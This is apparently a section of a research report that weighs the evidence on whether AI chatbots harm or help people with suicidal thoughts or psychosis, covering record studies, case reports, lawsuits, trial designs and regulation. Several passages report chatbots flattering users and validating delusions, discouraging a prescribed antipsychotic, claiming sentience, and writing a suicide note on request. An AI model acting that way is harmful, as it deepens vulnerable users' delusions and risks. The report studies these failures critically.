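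Lack of care may be a less important reason for using chatbots than writers often assume. In the same survey, 71.3% of participants were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for choosing AI, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. One participant feared being admitted to hospital because nobody else could look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. In the survey of 499 people with a condition, by contrast, 90% gave accessibility as a reason and 70% affordability, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. The two surveys offered different choices, and "accessible" could mean that a chatbot is available at night or that it replaces a therapist.

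Heavy chatbot use can be strongly linked to depression even when the chatbot harms nobody. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 200 are depressed. Depression makes heavy use more likely, so 30% of the depressed users become heavy users, compared with 10% of the others. If the chatbot has no effect on anyone's health, 60 of the 140 heavy users are depressed (43%), compared with 140 of the 860 light users (16%). If it instead cures a third of the depressed heavy users, 40 of the 140 heavy users would still be depressed (29%), so a simple comparison with light users would make a helpful chatbot look harmful.

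Usage data could just as easily understate harm, because people who feel worse after talking to a chatbot may stop using it, leaving heavy users whom it suits. Chatbots may also cause some of the link between heavy use and loneliness, if a lonely person keeps talking to one instead of calling a friend, becomes lonelier, and uses it more.

Researchers can adjust for loneliness or earlier symptoms if they have measured them, but few surveys measure every relevant factor. Following people over time may not show whether heavy chatbot use or worsening depression came first. Someone whose depression is about to get worse may start using a chatbot more during the first sleepless nights, weeks before a questionnaire detects the change, so the heavy use would appear to precede it.

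### What logs cannot show

A company's chat logs cover far more conversations than any survey, but they do not include a diagnosis. The same sentence about wanting to die could come from a person in danger, a novelist or a worried parent quoting a child. A user with bipolar disorder may show no sign of it in their chats for months. Clinicians can judge what a transcript suggests, but they cannot examine the user or ask further questions.

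Logs also usually end when the conversation does. If a user writes about suicide and never returns, they may have recovered, switched to another chatbot, gone to hospital or died. The developers of Ash only learned that one user's urge to self-harm had passed when the user came back and told them. Users who return are not a random sample of those who were in danger.

Linking chat logs to hospital and death records could show how many users came to harm after a conversation. Even complete records, however, would not show how many were harmed by the conversation, because they would not show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about suicide and is alive the next morning might otherwise have phoned a friend, told nobody, or died.

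## Clinical records and case reports of harm

Psychiatric records can show how patients were after they used a chatbot, whereas a company's logs usually end with the conversation. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, researchers in Denmark, searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. Their paper, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (2026), describes 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health, most often by worsening delusions. The study shows that psychiatrists are seeing such patients, but it does not establish how common they are.

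### The Danish record study

The patients had received inpatient, outpatient or emergency care between September 2022 and June 2025 in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. Staff had written more than ten million notes about them, according to *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026). The team searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, which they got by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these 181 notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

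| What the notes described | Patients |
|---|---|
| Potentially harmful use of any kind | 38 |
| Worsened delusions | 11 of the 38 |
| Worsened suicidal thoughts, or questions about ways to self-harm | 6 of the 38 |
| Calorie counting that worsened an eating disorder | 5 of the 38 |
| Learning about symptoms, informal talk therapy or company | 32 |
| Help with practical tasks | 20 |

The other harms included worsened mania and compulsive use by people with OCD seeking relief from intrusive thoughts. Some of these entries could describe the illness rather than an effect of the chatbot. For example, a patient who asked about ways to self-harm may already have been suicidal.

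### Why 38 in 54,000 is not a rate

The Danish figure of 38 in 54,000, or 0.07%, is not the share of chatbot users who come to harm, so its match with OpenAI's weekly figure for possible psychosis or mania is a coincidence. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, so a case entered the records only if the subject came up and someone wrote it down. The search terms would miss a note that mentioned only Gemini or Replika. The 54,000 also include an unknown number of people who never used a chatbot, and the study period began two months before ChatGPT's release.

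If 30% of the patients had used a chatbot, as in the German clinic survey described earlier, the 38 would be 0.23% of about 16,200 users. If only one harmed patient in ten was recorded in the notes, the rate would be 2.3%. But if most of the 38 would have deteriorated anyway, the rate of harm caused by chatbots could be below even 0.07%.

The notes are also a poor basis for comparing harm with benefit. Gioino (2026) reported in *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal* that chatbots relieved loneliness in "only 32" of nearly 54,000 cases. Those 32 patients also include people who used a chatbot to understand their symptoms or for informal therapy. More importantly, clinicians had no more reason to ask about helpful use than about harmful use, and probably less reason to record helpful use.

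Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes describing potential harm became more frequent over time. Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff and calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many cases went unrecorded, though many helpful uses must have gone unrecorded too. He also advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious about chatbots, which is reasonable while the size of the risk is unknown.

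### First episodes of psychosis in Tennessee

A larger search found a similar problem and a clue about who is vulnerable. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental-health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, from December 2022 to April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way, which left 73:

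- 28 whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis
- 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use
- 17 who had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes

Delusions about AI without documented chatbot use were therefore as common as harmful chatbot use. People with psychosis have long built new technology into their delusions, so a delusion about ChatGPT is not in itself evidence that ChatGPT contributed to it.

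Of the 28 patients with apparently harmful use, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users and 8 of the 28 with delusions about AI alone. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possible explanation is that doctors search harder for a cause when someone first becomes psychotic, and so ask more about recent habits.

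If early psychosis is the most dangerous time, the usual trial exclusions would not exclude everyone at risk, because a rule against psychotic disorders does not apply to someone who has not yet had an episode. Most of the 28 patients had a history of outpatient treatment and psychiatric medication, so some might well have qualified for a trial of a depression or anxiety app. But a trial with 100 or 200 participants would be unlikely to include anyone about to have a first episode.

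The 28 patients make up 0.013% of everyone in the search, and Bergson and colleagues write that this "converges with" OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The comparison means little because the hospital figure is the share of patients with documented harm over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are the shares of users and messages showing possible symptoms in a single week.

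### Testing one case against drug-safety criteria

When a patient falls ill after taking a drug, safety reviewers ask a standard set of questions to judge whether the drug was responsible. Reviewers can ask the same questions about a case that *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes.

The patient was a 26-year-old medical professional who took an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant and had never had psychosis or mania. After 36 hours without proper sleep, she began using GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model at the time. She asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him. But as she pressed it through another sleepless night, it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy.

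Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. She recovered on an antipsychotic and went home after seven days. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to using ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she became delusional again and spent three more days in hospital.

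| Question | Points towards the chatbot | Points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Did the exposure come before the illness? | Her conviction grew during a night of chatting | She was already short of sleep and looking for her brother's AI self |
| Is there a plausible mechanism? | The log shows ChatGPT encouraging the belief | Sleep loss and stimulants can also contribute to psychosis |
| Did she improve when the exposure stopped? | She recovered in hospital | Doctors also gave her antipsychotics, withheld the stimulant and treated her sleep |
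| Did the illness return with renewed exposure? | She relapsed after returning to ChatGPT | She was off the antipsychotic, back on the stimulant and short of sleep |

On the World Health Organization's scale for suspected drug reactions, this case would probably count as "possible", meaning that the timing fits but other causes could also explain the illness. A "probable" rating would require the other causes to be unlikely. Pierre and colleagues note that the delusions in her relapse arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which weakens what otherwise looks like the best evidence that the chatbot contributed to her illness. By then she was using a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

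Pierre and colleagues conclude from the log that the chatbot clearly helped her delusions form. The log is good evidence of this for the particular beliefs she developed, but weaker evidence that she would have stayed well without ChatGPT, since she might have developed a different delusion that week. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist not involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

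These criteria fit chatbots imperfectly because the user's illness partly determines the exposure. A tablet contains the same substance whoever takes it, but a chatbot's reply depends on what the user has written. A person who is becoming manic may chat all night because of the mania, and their unusual messages may draw stranger replies.

### Two cases with clearer causes

In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a case of mania that they think was more likely caused by drugs than by the chatbot. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. He slept about five hours in six nights. GPT-4o gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and played down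 the possibility that he was manic.

The chatbot may still have interfered with his treatment. In the emergency department he refused an antipsychotic, saying that a chatbot's advice had influenced him, and the transcript shows ChatGPT discouraging the drug. The evidence for this narrower claim is better than the evidence that the chatbot caused his psychosis. But he declined the same drug again weeks later, when his care plan restricted his chatbot use, so he might have refused it the first time without the chatbot's advice. He later reported that another language model, given the same prompt, had suggested seeing a doctor.

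In a different kind of case, the psychosis had a physical cause. *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who became convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning from a health experiment he had started after consulting ChatGPT. It remains unclear how far the chatbot's advice led him to take the bromide.

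### Chat logs from people who say they were harmed

Researchers have also collected logs from groups of people who report harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users, one of whom died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The logs came through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, an organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. A language model labelled the messages, and in a sample of 560 its labels matched the majority view of human readers 77.9% of the time.

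More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered or agreed with the user. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. The team also checked by hand every message the model had flagged as suicidal, and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9% (about seven).

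These seven or so replies are serious failures whatever their effect on the user. The high rate of flattery is harder to interpret because there was no comparison group. If chatbots flatter unharmed users just as often, flattery alone cannot explain why these 19 became delusional. The team also left out logs without signs of delusion, so the sample cannot show how often long conversations lead to delusions. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked longer and expressed more romantic interest.

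A larger collection, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), has less detail on each case. It includes 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Eleven mention suicidal thoughts, and four mention a death by suicide. About a third (32.4%) mention earlier mental illness, and 5.9% mention psychosis. Some of the other two-thirds may also involve earlier mental illness, because nobody examined these people and a relative may not know about an old diagnosis. By contrast, 25 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had a history of psychiatric medication, but a search of psychiatric records will naturally find people who have had treatment.

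Most people who gave a date for the start of the harm put it between April and September 2025. Newspapers published many of their first stories about chatbot delusions in those months, which may have led people to recognise or report their own experience. In one widely reported case, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT about pi in May 2025, and its replies soon described him as creating a new framework for understanding the world (Michigan Public, 2026).

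Brooks also helped put Moore and colleagues in touch with participants, some of whom had already told their stories to the press. The same person could therefore appear in a newspaper, a survey, a chat-log study and a lawsuit. Adding up cases from these sources would count some people more than once.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Sophie Rottenberg died in February 2025. She had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hidden them from those close to her. Months later, her best friend found the chat log on her laptop, and her mother shared the nearly 1,800 pages with NPR. Rottenberg had mostly used ChatGPT for everyday tasks, such as recipes and job applications, but had also told it to act as a therapist named Harry. ChatGPT advised her to seek professional help and gave her the number of a US crisis line. It twice refused to write a suicide note, but wrote one when she asked a third time.

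Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided in someone and "might be alive today". That is possible, but nobody can confirm it from the log, because Rottenberg might equally have told no one. A psychologist who read the log for NPR found that the chatbot never explored why she was hiding her thoughts from her therapist. That criticism holds whether or not a better reply would have saved her. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and told NPR that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses. The family chose not to sue, so no court will examine what part the chatbot played.

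The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before he died by suicide, have also sued. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the chatbot contributed to his death, and OpenAI denies having caused it. Moore and colleagues mention seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, filed in November 2025, with allegations that include dependency, delusions and suicide. In August 2026, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) reported that courts had still not decided whether the allegations in such lawsuits were true.

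Plaintiffs' lawyers write complaints to win cases, so they quote the messages that help their side, and a company's answer is just as selective. Litigation can still produce better evidence than a newspaper story, because a court can order both sides to hand over complete logs and internal documents. A settlement may end the case before the public sees this evidence. Even a verdict would address legal responsibility for only one death, and could not show how many other users were harmed.

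### What a collection of cases can establish

A single well-documented case can prove that a chatbot encouraged a delusion or helped with a suicide note. Several similar cases suggest a pattern, and their logs can show the order of events and point to a mechanism. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, likewise concludes that such cases can generate hypotheses about how chatbots reinforce delusions but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

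The main difficulty with case reports is that some people who use a chatbot would die by suicide whether or not they used it. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 10 in every 100,000 of them die by suicide each year, roughly the worldwide rate. That would be 100,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and many of those people would leave chat logs from their last weeks. Raising or lowering the risk by 1% would add or prevent 1,000 deaths a year, but a collection of case reports could look the same either way.

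The scoping review by Diel and colleagues shows how little research addresses this problem. It included 119 articles on how chatbots might harm mental health and used 32 of them to list 22 kinds of harm, ranging from false information and emotional dependence to the sudden shutdown of a service people rely on. All 32 were conceptual, so the list reflects experts' concerns. Privacy was mentioned most often, in 13 articles, but it may not be the most common harm. It remains unclear how often the 22 harms occur or how badly they affect people.

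Research on psychosis was especially limited. Of the seven articles in that category, six were conceptual and one tested chatbots with simulated users. Diel and colleagues note that their review cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good, because it excluded articles about benefits.

Two studies in the review suggest why cases are hard to interpret. In a randomised trial with 981 participants, outcomes did not differ significantly between the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. In a study that followed 3,843 adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Both results fit the idea that people who are already struggling turn to chatbots more, but neither rules out rare, severe harm of the kind described in the case reports.

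### People who credit a chatbot with keeping them alive

Other users report benefits. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them (about 3%) said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts.

Most of these accounts would also count as "possible" at best under the drug-safety criteria. The timing fits and the mechanism is plausible, since a conversation can calm someone or occupy them until an urge passes. But suicidal crises often pass without a chatbot, and a friend, a therapist or a night's sleep may also have helped. A student who felt better after using the chatbot in each of several crises would provide somewhat stronger evidence, though each crisis might have passed anyway. A full log of the conversations would also help.

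Accounts of harm and of benefit also reach researchers in different ways. Users' own accounts come only from survivors, who may credit a chatbot with helping them. However, a death leads relatives to search a laptop and perhaps to call a lawyer or a reporter, while someone who gets through a crisis leaves no record unless they choose to talk about it. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, told Gioino that nobody knows how far chatbots have been "remarkably helpful to a lot of people". Comparing the numbers of reported rescues and deaths would not settle this, because nobody knows what share of either is reported.

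Relief may also be temporary. Someone who credits a chatbot with getting them through one night may be in danger again a month later, and the students took the Replika survey only once.

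## How evaluation could cover people who were never tested

Researchers could learn much more about suicidal and psychotic users without assigning anyone to a dangerous product. They could admit people at risk to trials in stages, compare two acceptable crisis responses among people who already use a chatbot, or link chat logs to health records with users' consent. In the meantime, a product's label could list the groups nobody has tested it with.

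### Trials that admit people at higher risk

The SAFE framework that Jaroszewski and colleagues proposed after their review asks researchers to:

- **S**creen with a validated questionnaire about suicide, as well as a depression scale
- **A**ssess risk regularly during the trial
- **F**ormalise and justify the exclusion threshold before the trial starts
- **E**nsure that the published report names the measure and the threshold

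A reader of such a trial could tell whom it excluded and what happened to the people it admitted. However, regular assessment can itself act as a treatment and make a product look safer than it is.

SAFE does not settle where the threshold should be. A team could follow all four parts and still exclude anyone who has ever thought of suicide. The framework also leaves out psychosis, which would need its own screening questions.

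Staged admission would gradually raise the level of suicide risk at which a trial excludes people. The trial would first admit people who had suicidal thoughts in the past but have none now, then people who currently wish to be dead, and then people with active suicidal thoughts but no intent or plan. Ines, the hypothetical user from the first section, could join at the last stage. The body dysmorphic disorder trial admitted people from the first two groups, but no generative chatbot trial described so far has included people like Ines under close monitoring.

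Each stage needs a stopping rule based on an outcome common enough to count. Suppose suicidal thoughts get clearly worse in 10% of the comparison group. A trial would need about 196 people per group to detect a rise to 20%, using the formula in the section on statistics. A rule based on self-harm, which is rarer, would need thousands.

Finding no significant difference would not be enough to justify the next stage. If thoughts worsened in exactly 10% of both groups, a trial of this size still could not rule out an increase of about 6 percentage points. The team should therefore decide in advance how large an increase it must rule out, and an independent board should make the comparison.

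The main bias is that people who agree to weekly checks and phone calls may be safer, or more willing to accept help, than those who refuse. Participants must also be able to consent, keep their usual care and have a clinician who can reach them.

For psychosis, a similar sequence could start with people who have been well for a year since their last episode, then admit people whose symptoms are stable under treatment. Digital products for people with psychosis can reach the market. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FDA cleared Motivista, a non-conversational product, for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation.

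### Randomising the safeguard

People who already confide in a chatbot will probably keep doing so whether or not anyone studies them. A developer can leave their access unchanged and randomise only how the chatbot responds when it detects suicidal intent. One group might get a helpline number at once, while the other is first asked about immediate safety and then given the same number. The experiment would show which response works better, but not whether using the chatbot is better than not using it.

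The computer should assign each person to one response for the whole study, because if someone sees both in one night, researchers cannot tell which one helped. Taps on the helpline link would be a poor outcome measure, because they would favour whichever response shows the link sooner, even if fewer people went on to speak to anyone.

Self-harm is a better outcome to measure, but it requires many more participants. If 2% of flagged users received treatment for self-harm within 90 days, detecting a fall to 1.6% would take about 17,300 people per group. A hospital could not recruit that many. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a very large company could find enough participants within weeks even if only a few percent agreed to take part.

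The experiment would miss guarded users whom the detector doesn't flag. It could also lose people unevenly if one response makes more of them close the app and never return. Health records would reduce the second problem because they also cover people who have left the app.

Experts must regard both responses as acceptable, and both groups must keep every other safeguard. The developer should ask permission when people are well, perhaps when they open an account, because someone in a crisis can't be expected to read a consent form. An ethics board outside the company should approve the study. In 2014, Facebook researchers published an experiment that had altered the news feeds of 689,003 people without asking their permission for that experiment, and many researchers and users objected. An experiment on suicidal users would rightly face closer scrutiny.

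### Linking conversations to health records

Linking chat logs to health records would let researchers ask whether particular kinds of use or reply tend to come before harm.

In a case-control study, researchers would compare the earlier conversations of consenting users who had been treated for self-harm with those of similar users who had not. This is efficient when the outcome is rare, because they don't have to analyse millions of uneventful logs. But the two groups may differ in ways nobody recorded, such as a recent bereavement.

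A within-person comparison avoids some confounding by comparing each person with themselves at an earlier time. Suppose 400 people attempted suicide. Ninety had chatted for more than an hour the night before the attempt but not on the same night a week earlier. Sixty had chatted that long only on the earlier night, and the rest had done so on both nights or neither. The estimated odds ratio is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. Genes, childhood and long-term illness can't explain the difference, since they were the same in both weeks, but a crisis that began between the two nights could explain all of it by keeping people awake and making them want to talk.

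Studying changes that users did not choose would be more informative. When a company replaces its model, the chatbot's replies change on a known date, regardless of each user's state of mind. If the company moves users to the new model in random order, the update becomes a randomised trial of the old model against the new one. Such a trial could include people whom an ordinary trial would exclude, and all its participants would already have chosen to use a chatbot.

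Consent is the main ethical condition for linking users' chat logs to their medical records, but it biases the sample, because people who distrust the company will refuse and people with the most to hide may refuse too. Users should be able to withdraw without losing access to the service. They should also decide in advance whether researchers may use their logs if they die, because a study limited to survivors would miss the worst outcome. An independent body could link the records so that the company never sees medical histories and the hospital never sees chats.

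### Labels for untested groups

Users and doctors could learn from a label that nobody has tested a product in people with current suicidal thoughts or psychosis. The label would produce no new evidence, but it would stop readers from assuming that a good trial result applies to everyone. A company embarrassed by the label might also do the missing study.

*The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* found lists of unsuitable users on marketed products. Such a list can make it unclear whether a group is listed because researchers found harm or because they never tested the product on that group.

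From 1979, the FDA used letters on US drug labels to grade the risk of taking a drug in pregnancy. Category C could mean that the drug had harmed animals and no good human studies existed, or that nobody had studied it in animals or people, so the letter alone didn't show whether a drug had been tested. The FDA began replacing the letters with written summaries in 2015.

People in crisis may not read a label, and those who do may think it means they are unwelcome. The label should therefore include where to get help, and the company should not treat it as shifting responsibility to the user.

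### What pregnancy registries achieved

The closest precedent is medication in pregnancy. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960, regulators and researchers became wary of enrolling women who might conceive. A 1977 FDA guideline kept most of them out of early drug trials, and the agency reversed it in 1993. Pregnant women remained largely excluded, although many needed treatment for epilepsy, HIV or depression.

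Registries supplied much of the missing evidence. A pregnancy registry enrols women who are taking a drug, ideally before anyone knows how the pregnancy will turn out, and follows them to the birth. Early enrolment matters because a registry that records only harmed babies cannot be used to estimate how often harm occurs. A chatbot registry would likewise need to enrol people before a crisis, unlike the case collections in the previous section, which began with people who had already come to harm.

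The method worked, but slowly. The FDA approved the epilepsy drug valproate in 1978. Robert and Guibaud linked it to spina bifida in 1982, using a birth-defects registry in Lyon, but Meador and colleagues did not report lower IQ scores in three-year-olds whose mothers had taken it until 2009. Adam, Polifka and Friedman (2011) estimated that drugs whose risk in pregnancy was initially undetermined took an average of 27 years to receive a more precise rating.

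Surveillance can also raise a false alarm. In Botswana in 2018, researchers following births found serious defects of the brain or spine in 4 of 426 babies whose mothers had been taking the HIV drug dolutegravir when they conceived. The rate, 0.94%, was about eight times that with other HIV drugs. Regulators issued warnings, and some countries restricted the drug for women. By 2022, continued surveillance had found 10 cases in about 9,460 births, or 0.11%, the same as the rate with other HIV drugs. In the meantime, some women had missed out on a better treatment.

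A chatbot registry would be harder to run in several ways:

- A doctor prescribes valproate and can invite the patient to join a registry. Nobody prescribes ChatGPT.
- Pharmacies record which drug a patient received and when. Hospitals have no such record of chatbot use, and the company that does have one doesn't know what happened to the user.
- Valproate was the same substance in 2009 as in 1978. OpenAI's default model was GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Instant by May 2026.
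- A pregnancy ends within about nine months, whereas a suicidal crisis or psychotic episode has no expected date.

The frequent model changes also offer an advantage, because random-order updates can provide a comparison that no pregnancy registry had.

### What authorities require

The FDA's most direct discussion of these products took place on 6 November 2025, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative-AI devices for mental health. The committee considered an invented example, a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the members wanted:

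- trial participants who reflect patients in real-world settings
- analysis of adverse events and of the cases a device fails to detect
- a better comparison than a waiting list
- monitoring after release that mirrors the evidence collected before it
- labels that cover limitations of use and the data behind the product

The committee was more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate to severe depression. A developer could respond by testing and labelling a product only for mild symptoms. The trial would then match the label, but people with more severe symptoms might still use the product once it was on open sale.

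The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that several speakers challenged the boundary between treatment and general wellness. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research called the distinction flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, argued that well-designed wellness chatbots are low-risk and that existing rules are adequate. The Ash audit supports part of his case, since Ash seldom failed to offer crisis resources, but the audit did not track whether users came to harm. Zuckerman's point is also about who uses a product, which its maker cannot control by stating what the product is for.

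Other speakers proposed ways to get better data. Leo Celi and a colleague from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted companies to give independent researchers direct access for testing, including simulated crises. Two speakers from the consultancy Healthsperien called for a national registry of long-term outcomes. A registry limited to authorised devices could not have enrolled anyone, because the FDA had not authorised any generative-AI device for mental health. Moen found this was still true in late September 2026.

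Moen also writes that nothing public followed the meeting, but the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative-AI medical devices on 18 August. Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* (2026) explains that the proposed approach would match requirements to a device's clinical importance and autonomy. Developers would first test a device's competence without patients, then confirm it clinically. They might also have to monitor the underlying model, which another company may change. The discussion paper, which contains 26 questions, is not even draft guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

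State laws come closer to covering the chatbots that people use. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued. The law defines companion chatbots by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it may cover general-purpose products, though operators could dispute this.

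| Rules | Do they cover general-purpose chatbots? | Do they yield data on what happens to users? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Not unless the maker intends a medical use | Yes for authorised devices, through trials and monitoring |
| California's SB 243 | Possibly | No, only annual counts of crisis referrals and descriptions of protocols |
| New York's AI companion law (in force since November 2025) | Only those that simulate a continuing human relationship | No, it requires a crisis protocol and reminders that the companion is not human |
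| Illinois's AI therapy law (2025) | Only if someone offers them as therapy | No, it restricts therapy by AI |
| UK device rules | Not unless the maker intends a medical purpose | Partly, through reports of serious incidents |

California's referral count will be hard to interpret. If a company reports 200,000 referrals one year and 300,000 the next, it may have gained users, improved its detector, lowered its threshold or made people more distressed. The report cannot contain personal identifiers, so nobody could use it to find out what happened after a referral. Adding the number of users, the detector's error rates and the share of people who reached help would make the figures more useful without identifying anyone.

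Under guidance published in 2025 by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), whether a digital mental-health product counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose and what it does. Since June 2025, device makers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor products after release and report serious incidents. These reports can reveal unexpected harms, but calculating the rate of harm also requires knowing how many people used the product and how many incidents went unreported.

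Several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Legal investigations like this one could obtain internal records that researchers never see. But investigators would select those records to decide whether a company broke the law, rather than to estimate how often people come to harm.

### What companies monitor

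No regulator collects outcomes for general-purpose chatbots, so most monitoring is up to the companies. They design their monitoring systems mainly to improve the next reply or alert someone.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, which are notes written by a separate model to carry warning signs between conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. They address a weakness that OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which is that safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer.

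In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, the notes increased safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. Changes to how ChatGPT handles long single conversations increased them by 50%. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% safe replies or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could lead ChatGPT to treat someone who is not suicidal as if they were. The system also covers only self-harm and harm to others, so it does not help with a delusion that builds up over weeks.

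OpenAI also uses human reviewers. In August 2025 it was sending conversations about planned violence to a small team that could ban users and refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police because it wanted to respect users' privacy. The Pulitzer Center's account of reviewers who could not keep up suggests that such a team is slow to help people in danger and is also a poor source of statistics.

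The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, including its parental alerts, with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched it in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the group's researchers thought it should have made. More than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent produced no alerts about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of conversations on such subjects. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and discussed harming herself for 15 minutes, and other sessions that lasted up to an hour. A 2026 Tech Times UK headline gives the overall count: "ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts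 Across 450 Prompts."

OpenAI objected that account links take several hours to activate and that the testers had not waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still sent no alerts, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). The delay could explain some of the missing alerts, but not those from accounts that had passed the activation period. Parents also may not know that a new link offers no protection for its first few hours.

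One crisis can involve many prompts, and not every prompt called for an alert, so two alerts in 450 prompts is not a detection rate. Measuring the failure rate would require counting separate crises, agreeing on which ones deserved an alert, and testing accounts of different ages. OpenAI could publish such a test, along with how many real alerts parents received and how many they considered justified.

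### Objections to closer monitoring

Privacy is the most serious objection, because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the company's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) added that Europe's top court had made the company that collects the data responsible for informing users. This reading was for product development, but users who feel deceived about it are unlikely to consent to having their conversations read for crisis response. Privacy is therefore a good reason to require separate, voluntary consent and independent custody of the data, but a weaker reason to do no research, since the company already holds the conversations.

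The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. In the earlier example of a rare condition, only 6% of flagged users were real cases when the detector had 99% specificity. Showing the other 94% a helpline number does little harm, but calling their parents or the police could do a lot. A company should therefore require stronger evidence for more intrusive responses, and a study should count the harm to people who were wrongly flagged.

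Monitoring could also drive away the people it is meant to protect. Someone who fears a hospital admission may stop mentioning suicide once they learn that staff might read the chat. Fewer conversations would be flagged, which the company might report as an improvement. Introducing monitoring in some places before others would help to detect this problem. If disclosures fell only where monitoring had begun, while anonymous surveys found as many suicidal users as before, people were probably hiding their thoughts.

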